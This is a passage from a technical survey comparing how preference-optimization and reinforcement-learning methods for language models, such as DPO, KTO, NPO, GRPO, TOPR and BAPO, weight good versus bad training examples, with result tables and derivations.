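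*Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) describes tuning KTO's two constants for supportive conversation. It reports that all the preference losses it tried worked well and that some beat DPO. To make data for KTO, the researchers split preference pairs and removed duplicates. Removing duplicates can unbalance a dataset that began as pairs, because a good answer with three rejected partners becomes one desirable example and three undesirable ones.

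### Comparisons by other groups

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on preference pairs that the models had generated from GSM8K's training problems. All the losses used the same code and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The table gives GSM8K scores.

| Model size | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.81 |
| 1.5B | 31.16 | 49.08 | 51.15 |
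| 3B | 10.69 | 14.44 | 15.31 |
| 7B | 75.82 | 83.85 | 80.21 |

KTO scored 3.6 points below DPO at 7 billion parameters. The two were close at the smaller sizes, and a separate set of runs at 1.5 billion, with five random seeds for each loss, showed no significant difference. The scores at 3 billion are low because the model often failed to write its answer in the expected format. Formatting may also explain part of KTO's deficit at 7 billion, where Li found that KTO's answers followed the format less reliably than DPO's. That deficit could also be partly luck, because it comes from a single run of each loss, and scores at 1.5 billion varied by about 2 points between seeds.

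Li also tested 18 other variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and found that none significantly beat the original. This is limited evidence that they perform equally, because the test would have missed an improvement of 1 or 2 points. Even ORPO, which scored 4.1 points above DPO, fell short of the strict threshold Li used to account for many comparisons. DPOP, which raises the chosen weight when the chosen response loses probability, came second with a lead of 3.9 points.

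Lee and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on small samples of general, medical and business data, using models based on Mistral and Llama. KTO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in nine of twelve comparisons. Its largest lead was with a Llama model trained on about 11,000 medical pairs, where it scored 14.2% and DPO scored 7.8%. Its largest deficit was with a Mistral model trained on about 1,100 medical pairs, where it scored 6.4% and DPO scored 8.7%. In the earlier experiments by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, KTO trailed DPO on two of four datasets.

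Using the same learning rate for both losses makes such results hard to interpret. Li's rate was twice DPO's usual default for models of about 8 billion parameters and a fifth of KTO's default. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, used $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for both losses, a hundredth of KTO's recommended rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when preference data has little noise and few contradictions, so the ranking may depend on the dataset even after careful tuning.

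### Does the quality of chosen responses matter more?

Most of the KTO experiments vary the number of good and bad answers, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) varies their quality. The researchers used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on different combinations of those responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

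| Chosen / rejected | OpenAssistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low quality to best raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high quality to worst raised it by 2.9. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate these effects. Raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap by using worse rejected responses, with the chosen ones unchanged, added 0.8 to 1.4. Per unit of the reward model's score, raising both responses added 2.3 to 4 points,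 while lowering the rejected one added 0.3 to 0.9.

For general chat, improving the chosen responses seems to help more than looking for a particular quality of rejected response. The evidence is more limited for other abilities. With UltraFeedback data, GSM8K scores varied over a range of 1.8 points when the chosen response changed, and over the same range when the rejected response changed. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend in scores with rejected quality, but with UltraFeedback data, scores on AlpacaEval, general knowledge and instruction following all fell steadily as the rejected responses improved.

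Their theoretical argument doesn't establish that chosen responses matter more, either. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Only the ratio of the two distributions matters. Doubling how often an answer appears among the chosen responses has the same effect as halving how often it appears among the rejected ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, either change multiplies the answer's unnormalized probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Pan and colleagues add, correctly, that two sets of rejected responses can produce similar models if they differ only in answers that almost never appear among the chosen ones, though this depends on the datasets.

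A second theorem covers the case where the model generates new rejected responses during training. At the start, DPO gives every pair a weight of $\beta/2$. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples, so the push against rejected responses cancels on average and the update is close to SFT on the chosen ones. In the experiments, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 35.8, both using the best UltraFeedback responses.

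Fixed rejected responses from other sources don't cancel in this way. DPO with the best and worst responses scored only 0.7 points above SFT on AlpacaEval, but 3.3 points above it on instruction following and 5.1 points above it on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model seems to have learned something from the rejected responses that AlpacaEval barely measures.

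Kim and colleagues tried improving only the chosen responses by sampling several from the model and keeping the one with the highest reward. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. After a second round of sampling and training, it won 58.6%, although it had also trained for longer.

### Cheaper rejected responses from smaller models

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found a case where the rejected responses make a substantial difference. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code, first by imitating GPT-4o's solutions to about 76,000 problems and then with DPO on about 24,000 others. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected one always failed at least one test. They varied only the source of the failed solutions.

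Mistakes from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the model's own mistakes in all 18 combinations that Cai and colleagues tried. The model's own mistakes are a common choice because they look like the errors it most needs to correct. But rejected responses from a 3-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate by 3.1 points on programming and 1.9 on mathematics, compared with mistakes from the original 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller models' mistakes also took an estimated 2 to 108 times less computation to produce. Training still needs correct responses, which take a lot of computation.

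They also mixed mistakes from the original 14-billion-parameter model with those from a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. As the smaller model's share rose from 0% to 100%, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. The chosen responses stayed the same, so this gain can only come from the rejected ones.

Cai and colleagues then changed the rejected responses to find out what made them useful:

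- **Gibberish.** Meaningless text of the same length did little better than more SFT on the chosen responses, except for the smallest model.
- **Mistakes from other prompts.** Assigning real failed solutions to the wrong problems beat gibberish at every size, by up to 1.28 points.
- **Shuffled code.** Even after scrambling the tokens of those mismatched solutions, they still beat gibberish, by up to 0.73 points.

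Part of the benefit therefore comes from making text that looks like code less likely, without teaching the model about a specific error. Another part depends on how likely the rejected response is under the model. Among a small model's attempts at the same problem, the less likely ones made better rejected responses. For one source, using them gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for more likely attempts with closely matched test results and length.

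Cai and colleagues explain this by how much the incorrect solution overlaps with the correct one. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a solution that returns the smallest differs from the correct one in the way that matters for the task. A near miss that returns the largest number but never a negative one shares most of the correct solution, so pairing the two provides less contrast. This resembles the overlap between gradients that causes displacement, although the likelihood changes that Cai and colleagues tracked during training did not account for the ranking of sources.

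The result is harder to reconcile with the squeezing effect, in which making unlikely text even less likely concentrates probability on the model's top choices. This may do little harm in programming, and could even help when the top choice is usually correct. It might do more harm in open-ended writing, which these experiments did not cover. The models had also already learned to imitate GPT-4o, which may have prevented the damage D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw when they paired a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's own.

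### Training on selected pairs

Another way to use less data is to drop the least useful pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, scored each pair by how closely its gradient aligned with the average gradient on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 pairs into three equal groups by score and continued DPO on each group. The middle group worked best. Low-scoring pairs made the model worse at ranking new pairs, and high-scoring pairs led to overfitting.

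Computing these scores took about ten hours for a model with 1 billion parameters, so the paper introduces an approximation that takes five minutes. It combines a pair's current margin with the difference between the pair's loss under the model and its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. Training on the pairs selected this way used 50% to 64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it.

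This saves training time but not labeling work. Both parts of the score depend on knowing which response was chosen, so someone has to label every pair before the method can discard any. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that helps one model can harm another, so a developer can't safely select a small dataset once and reuse it for every later model.

### A few pairs and many unlabeled answers

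Semi-supervised methods do reduce the number of labels. SSPO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, combines a small set of preference pairs with a large set of ordinary prompts and answers. It uses SimPO's length-normalized reward and works as follows:

1. It estimates how the rewards of chosen and rejected responses are distributed in the labeled pairs.
2. It finds the threshold that separates the two groups with the fewest errors.
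3. It labels each unpaired answer good if its reward is above the threshold and bad otherwise, then trains on these guesses along with the pairs.

The threshold changes as the model learns. Early labels are unreliable, so the pairs start with all the weight. Their weight then decays toward their share of the data, which is 2.9% (611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers).

The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SPA is an earlier method in which the model labels its own answers.

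| Method | Labeled pairs | Mistral-7B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 611 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| DPO | 6,113 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| KTO | 6,113 | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| SPA | 6,113 | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| SSPO | 611 | 26.7 | 14.8 |
| SSPO | 6,113 | 30.0 | 20.7 |

On Mistral, SSPO with 611 pairs beat every other method trained on ten times as many. On Llama, KTO with 6,113 pairs scored nearly 2 points higher than SSPO with 611. DPO gained only 1 point on either model from the tenfold increase in labels, so the number of pairs probably wasn't limiting it.

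A toy experiment raises doubts about how much SSPO learns from its labels. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. With ten labeled pairs and 1,000 unpaired examples, SSPO was right 84% of the time. When Lee and colleagues reversed half the labels, so that overall they no longer indicated which word was better, SSPO was still right 76% of the time. Most of that accuracy must have come from something other than the labels, perhaps the language model's existing tendencies.

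The same question applies to the main results. The unpaired answers came from UltraChat, a collection of generally helpful AI-written dialogues. Lee and colleagues give an example in which SSPO reproduces the step-by-step layout of an UltraChat answer about sewing on a button, but plain imitation could also teach that layout. More imitation might add little, since the models had already trained on UltraChat. A run that combined DPO on the 611 pairs with SFT on the same 20,786 answers would show how much the guessed labels contribute.

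## Training on only good or only bad examples, and reweighting them in reinforcement learning

The cleanest way to test what good or bad examples contribute is to remove one kind entirely. In a weight sweep, both kinds still change the same parameters, so a better score could come from either. If a model trained only on bad examples improves, the gain must come from the penalties, because the model has no good examples to imitate. Training only on good examples is easy because it is ordinary imitation, but training only on bad ones requires a loss that works without good examples.

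### Learning from bad answers alone

The obvious way to train on only bad examples is to reverse supervised fine-tuning and minimize $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each bad answer. This loss has no lower bound, because a log-probability can decrease without limit. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-p$, so the gradient grows as the token becomes less likely and is largest when its probability is near zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a destructive force that drives the logits toward minus infinity until the model degenerates.

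Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, minimizes $-\log(1-p)$ for each unwanted token. This loss has a minimum of zero, and it pushes the token's logit down with strength $p$. When $p$ is 0.01, the push is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the plain penalty. The method suits repetition, where specific tokens are the problem. A wrong solution to a math problem consists mostly of acceptable tokens, and unlikelihood training would push down hardest on the ones with the highest probability.

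NPO (negative preference optimization), from research on machine unlearning, scores the whole answer. With $r$ for the log-ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities, its loss and the resulting weight on the bad answer are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r), \qquad w = 2\,\sigma(\beta r)$$

Apart from scale, NPO's loss is DPO's without the chosen response, and also BCO's loss on undesirable examples without the reward shift. The weight starts at 1, as in the plain penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops to 0.54 when the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and to 0.036 when it has fallen by 40. If the gradient of the log-probability kept a length of 1, a thousand steps at a learning rate of 1 would lower the log-probability by 1,000 under the plain penalty and by about 53 under NPO. A smaller $\beta$ limits this drop less, and as $\beta$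 approaches zero NPO becomes the plain penalty.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that accepts good answers, bad answers or both. It raises the average log-probability of the good ones, lowers that of the bad ones, and adds $\beta$ times the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi_\theta)$ as a penalty. Minimizing this divergence amounts to imitating the reference model's own answers. With bad answers alone, training maximizes

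$$\sum_y \big[\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - p^-(y)\big]\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $p^-$ is the distribution of bad answers. This has an upper limit only if no bracket is negative. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are bad and the examples are a fair sample of them. Then $p^-$ is twice $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every bad answer, so $\beta$ must be at least 2. At exactly 2, the best model is the reference model with its bad answers removed, which is also what imitating the good half would produce. At $\beta = 3$, the share of bad answers falls only to 25%. In this idealized case, where every answer's probability can move freely, bad answers teach exactly what good ones do.

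### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Most experiments that remove one side use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones. GRPO weights each answer's gradient by its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

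$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, so the totals for correct and incorrect answers are +3.46 and −3.46. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives this balance for any success rate. GRPO therefore adjusts automatically for unequal numbers of good and bad examples, while KTO's users do this by hand with $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$. A group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect has no effect.

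Developers usually make several updates on each batch of answers, so GRPO uses clipping, a safeguard from PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older reinforcement learning method. Clipping tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, typically by 20%, the token no longer contributes to the gradient.

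### Removing the correct or the incorrect answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each. One run used only the correct answers and another only the incorrect ones. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 also depends on how varied the model's attempts are.

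| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only by penalizing wrong answers raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO's 13.1, without reducing Pass@256. Training only on correct answers also raised accuracy, but it made the model's answers less varied. Given four or more attempts per MATH problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. The AIME results at 256 attempts are much less certain because that test has 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is only two problems.

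The contrast was sharper for Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length in one mode and answer more directly in another. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode. Training on only incorrect answers raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in its reasoning mode, while training on only correct answers did not improve it.

These differences are surprising, because the two runs have the same objective. The probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer sum to one, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Averaged over everything the model might write, the two gradients are identical:

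$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) \;=\; -\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Any difference between the runs must therefore come from sampling only eight answers, reusing them for several updates, or details such as clipping. Sampling alone could explain much of the lost variety. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, the correct-only run still raises the probability of the ones it drew. These updates average out to zero, but chance differences build up, and correct approaches the model rarely samples can disappear. The incorrect-only run makes no update on such a problem.

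Zhu and colleagues also credit the way a penalty shifts probability toward other tokens the model already favors. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell quickly when they trained on correct answers and stayed near its starting level when they trained on incorrect ones.

The basic REINFORCE algorithm weights each answer's gradient by its reward. Weighted REINFORCE, the last row of the table, trains on both correct and incorrect answers but multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. After hundreds of updates, training on incorrect answers alone began to lower performance, while the weighted version maintained it.

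### Three kinds of base model

Six months later, *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on three models with different training histories. The run that trained on both correct and incorrect answers used DAPO, a version of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit.

| Base model | Correct only | Incorrect only | Both |
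|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, pretrained heavily on mathematics | Improves | Improves | Improves most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | Reward drops, then recovers as the model guesses answers without reasoning | Reward fluctuates and the text becomes garbled | Improves |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason at length | Gets worse | Gets worse | Improves |

Only the math model, which comes from the same family as Zhu and colleagues' main model, improved when trained on only correct or only incorrect answers. Even then, training on incorrect answers alone only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. Tang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of answers are necessary and that the earlier result holds only for certain models.

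Tang and colleagues also made sixteen updates on each batch of answers, compared with four for Zhu and colleagues, so by the last updates their model had moved further from the version that wrote the answers. They trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw to appear. The garbled text may come partly from training on old answers and training for so long, and only a run with the same schedule could separate these causes from the choice of model.

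In both studies, training on correct answers lowered entropy, a measure of diversity, while training on incorrect ones preserved it. Responses became shorter with correct answers and longer with incorrect ones. On the DeepSeek model, training on only incorrect answers led to lower rewards on the training problems than training on only correct ones, but better results on new problems.

Using the math model, Tang and colleagues also multiplied the advantages of either correct or incorrect answers by factors from 0.2 to 5. Giving correct answers half their usual weight relative to incorrect ones produced the best results on new problems. Doubling the advantages on one side had about the same effect as halving those on the other, as expected with AdamW, which largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. For each of the three models, Weighted REINFORCE beat DAPO by an average of 0.8 to 1.2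 points across five benchmarks, although Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using those same benchmarks.

Their method, A3PO, raised the averages by 3.3 to 4.6 points over DAPO. It doubles the weight on the least likely fifth of tokens in correct answers and on the most likely fifth in incorrect ones, then returns both to normal over 200 steps. Consistent with the squeezing effect, separate tests found that extra weight on likely tokens in incorrect answers raised entropy, while extra weight on unlikely tokens in those answers lowered it.

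### Why fresh failures are safer

The policy gradient, which is the gradient of the expected reward $R$, explains why the age of the samples matters:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

Reinforcement learning weights each answer by its current probability. Sampling from the current model does this automatically, because a failure that has become a hundred times less likely appears a hundredth as often. When a developer reuses stored answers from an older model, they are weighted by the older model's probabilities, which never change. The penalty then stays at full strength on failures the current model no longer produces.

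The table compares the average push on one failure as its log-probability falls. The last column also applies to a stored failure if the developer multiplies the failure's weight by its current probability divided by its original probability.

| Fall in log-probability | Plain penalty, stored answer | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | Fresh sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
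| 10 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.000045 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.036 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

Even newly generated answers can be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model often give the same token slightly different probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that training on incorrect answers widened this gap, and that giving those answers more weight widened it further.

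### Shifting the baseline

REINFORCE usually subtracts a baseline $V$ from every reward, so an answer's weight is $R - V$. When answers are sampled from the current model, the choice of baseline does not affect the average update, because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over those answers. Over stored answers from an older model, the average gradient instead points toward imitating that model, so the choice of baseline changes the model that training produces.

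Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where training ends for a model whose answer probabilities can move freely. Suppose an older model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with 0.3 and incorrect answer C with 0.2. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the mean reward is 0.8. Training on the older model's answers until the probabilities stop changing gives the following values.

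| Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 (correct answers only) | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 (the mean) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (incorrect answers only) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A higher baseline puts more weight on failures and makes the model's outputs less varied. In the last row, penalizing only C eliminates B, even though B is correct. Zhu and colleagues saw the reverse with nearly fresh samples.

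In this example losing B does no harm, since A is also correct. But a language model faces many problems at once, and Arnal and colleagues expected the same loss of variety to damage it. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, refreshing the model that generated the answers only every 250 updates. With the baseline at each group's mean, all seven repeated runs on Llama 8B collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. Among the stable settings, accuracy on the training problems tended to rise as the baseline approached the mean, so learning from failures still helped until it made training unstable.

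The recommended shift is small. Rewards in these runs were +1 and −1, so on a problem the model solves half the time, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.1 and each incorrect one −0.9. If all eight answers are wrong, training slightly raises the probability of each. For this reason, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret the shift as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of the older model. On this interpretation, the benefit may come more from staying close to that model than from favoring correct answers.

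*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides an outside comparison of asymmetric REINFORCE and GRPO on stale data. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 over seven benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but lower on the three sets of harder competition problems, including 4.3 points lower on AIME 2025.

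### Tapering old failures

Le Roux and colleagues restore the missing factor directly. Their method, TOPR, gives every correct answer a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, and every incorrect answer a weight of

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the model that wrote the answer. They prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that any fixed minimum weight on the failures would remove it.

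The TOPR paper tested the method by training Llama 3 8B on stored solutions to GSM8K problems. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end most of its outputs were degenerate. PPO soon stopped improving because most of its data had moved outside the clipping range. DPO did better but remained well below TOPR. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but scored substantially lower than TOPR. This is the clearest evidence that fading the weight on failures matters, since the same stored failures that ruined the model at a constant weight improved it when their weight faded.

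Tapering the correct answers in the same way worked less well when they were scarce. When a correct answer lost probability, its weight also fell, leaving too little to raise its probability again. KTO has the same weakness.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance by changing the baseline $c$. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the effective share becomes

$$\tilde p = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1+c)}$$

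With half the answers correct and $c = 0.7$, the effective share of correct answers is 15%. Accuracy peaked at an effective share of 10% to 20%, whether the dataset contained 10% or 50% correct answers. These figures leave out the taper, which reduces the weight of failures as they become less likely. If failures become 20 times less likely, the effective share of correct answers rises from 15% to 78%.

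Choosing the data worked slightly better than changing the baseline. A later experiment with repeated rounds of sampling kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the dataset with failures. This raised GSM8K accuracy to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling.

### BAPO's moving limits

Good and bad answers can come to contribute unequally to GRPO's loss even though their advantages sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) traces one such imbalance to training in which the model changes while other machines are still generating answers. Each answer's contribution depends on its current log-probability, and these log-probabilities diverge even when the advantages stay balanced. Less likely answers also tend to have larger gradients, so failures can come to dominate the update.

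*BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens from correct answers were a minority both in number and in contribution to the loss. Failures were more common early in training, and answers to hard problems were longer. Loosening the lower clipping limit, which lets training penalize failures for longer, worsened performance and made entropy fall faster. Loosening the upper limit, which lets correct answers gain more, improved performance.

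BAPO adjusts both limits before each update until tokens from correct answers supply at least 40% of the loss or the limits reach the end of their ranges. The upper limit can rise from 1.2 to 3.0, and the lower limit from 0.6 to 0.9. Raising the lower limit removes tokens from incorrect answers from the gradient sooner.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 66.9 | 59.0 |
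| 7B | GRPO | 69.2 | 59.2 |
| 7B | BAPO | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| 32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| 32B | GRPO | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| 32B | BAPO | 87.1 | 80.0 |

BAPO beat GRPO by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Each test has 30 problems, so even the largest gain means only one more problem solved per attempt, though Xi and colleagues averaged scores over 16 attempts.

### Correct answers that fail to gain probability

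Good and bad answers can overlap even when they are freshly sampled. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO sometimes raises the probability of correct answers only slightly, or even lowers it. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, after the similar effect in DPO.

For example, if six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one has −1.73. A step that appears in one correct solution and both incorrect ones receives a total push of about −2.9, even though it may be sound. Correct solutions that resemble the incorrect ones are therefore most at risk. A step that appears in all eight receives no net push.

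Deng and colleagues' remedy keeps all the answers but reduces the penalty on tokens in incorrect answers when penalizing them would greatly lower the probability of correct answers. It estimates this effect by comparing the tokens' hidden embeddings with those of tokens in correct answers from the same group. This improved math results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. GAW-PO applies the same principle to DPO, using gradients computed before training.

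*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write incorrect solutions with plausible reasoning, on the grounds that these teach more than obvious errors. But plausible failures also share the most text with correct solutions, and Cai and colleagues found near misses less useful than other mistakes in offline training for code. The value of plausible failures may therefore depend on whether the loss can avoid penalizing the shared steps.

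### How much weight failures should get

Some of this research finds that failures drive learning, and some recommends reducing their influence. To make the recommendations easier to compare, the table expresses them as shares of the total weight for a problem that the model solves half the time, ignoring differences in length.

| Method | Updates before new answers | Share of weight on correct answers |
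|---|---|---|
| Weighted REINFORCE | 4 | 9% |
| Best ratio in Tang and colleagues' sweep | 16 | 33% |
| GRPO | varies | 50% |
| Asymmetric REINFORCE | 250 | 55% |
| TOPR | one pass over stored data | 10–20% before tapering |
| BAPO | varies | at least 40% after clipping |

BAPO reduces the influence of failures but can still leave them with more than half the weight. Arnal and colleagues move the balance only slightly away from GRPO's. The apparent conflict therefore comes mostly from differences in how long answers stay in use and whether the penalty fades. Methods can put most of the weight on failures if they use nearly fresh answers or let the penalty fade, but those that reuse old answers at full weight have to limit the weight on failures.

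The best method also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Zhu and colleagues' case for penalizing wrong answers rests largely on results with many attempts, where variety helps. With a single attempt, training on correct answers alone gave the best AIME score of any method they tried. Base models also differ in how much useful knowledge a penalty can bring out, and nearly all these experiments used mathematics problems and models derived from Qwen or Llama.

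### What carries over to offline preference losses

DPO, KTO and their variants usually train on stored answers, so the results on stale data apply to them most directly. A penalty on a stored answer should fade as that answer becomes unlikely. The penalties in NPO, BCO and Bounded-DPO do this. DPO's does so only partly, because its weight depends on the margin between the two answers and does not fade when both lose probability together. DeepSeek addresses a similar risk in reinforcement learning by masking some negative sequences.

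The success of training on failures alone probably does not carry over, since it relied on nearly fresh samples and on models that were already strong in the subject. Generating new rejected responses during DPO is not a substitute unless someone also checks them, because penalties on all of the model's new answers, good and bad, cancel out on average.

The best ratios from reinforcement learning don't transfer to offline preference data either. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the correct answers itself and a program verifies them, so raising their probability is fairly safe. In offline data, the chosen response may be worse than what the model would write. Reducing the chosen weight in DPO to a tenth, based on Zhu and colleagues' results, would also put the ratio of chosen to rejected weight far below the level at which overlapping gradients stop lowering the chosen response's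 probability.

Pass@k, which measures whether any of k attempts is correct, would be a useful metric for preference-loss experiments, most of which scored a single answer per prompt. With single-answer scoring on MATH, training on correct answers alone looked almost as good as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues saw its disadvantage only when they let the model try several times.

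## Weightings reported by builders of released and deployed models

Several developers have published the losses they used to train their released models and explained why they changed the balance between good and bad examples. Few have published a comparison that isolates the effect of that change. The most detailed comparison comes from the developers of a phone assistant, who tested models trained with different KTO weights on live users.

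### Llama 3 and TeleChat2

Meta trained Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists two changes to the DPO loss. Meta added an NLL term on the chosen response, with a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the probability of chosen responses from falling. It also removed formatting tokens from the preference loss.

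Meta doesn't specify whether its code summed the NLL term over tokens or averaged it. Given Meta's $\beta$ of 0.1 and an average response length of 284 tokens, the good response's weight would start at 5 times the bad response's if the code summed the term, and at about 1.01 times if it averaged it.

Meta explains both changes but reports no comparison with training that omits them. Other parts of the recipe may also have reduced displacement. Meta trained only on pairs whose chosen response annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better", and it mostly used the newest data, from its best recent models. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with clearly different responses caused no displacement in their refusal experiment, so the NLL term may have had less displacement to prevent. But Meta's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ was twenty times the usual DPO default for models of about 8 billion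 parameters, which could have made a stabilizing term more necessary.

TeleAI, the AI institute of China Telecom, adopted both changes for models with 35 and 115 billion parameters. In *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report using the same NLL coefficient and the same $\beta$, and masking the tokens that end a response. They call the NLL term crucial for performance, but they cite another group's paper for this and don't compare scores with and without it, so it is unclear whether they tested the term themselves.

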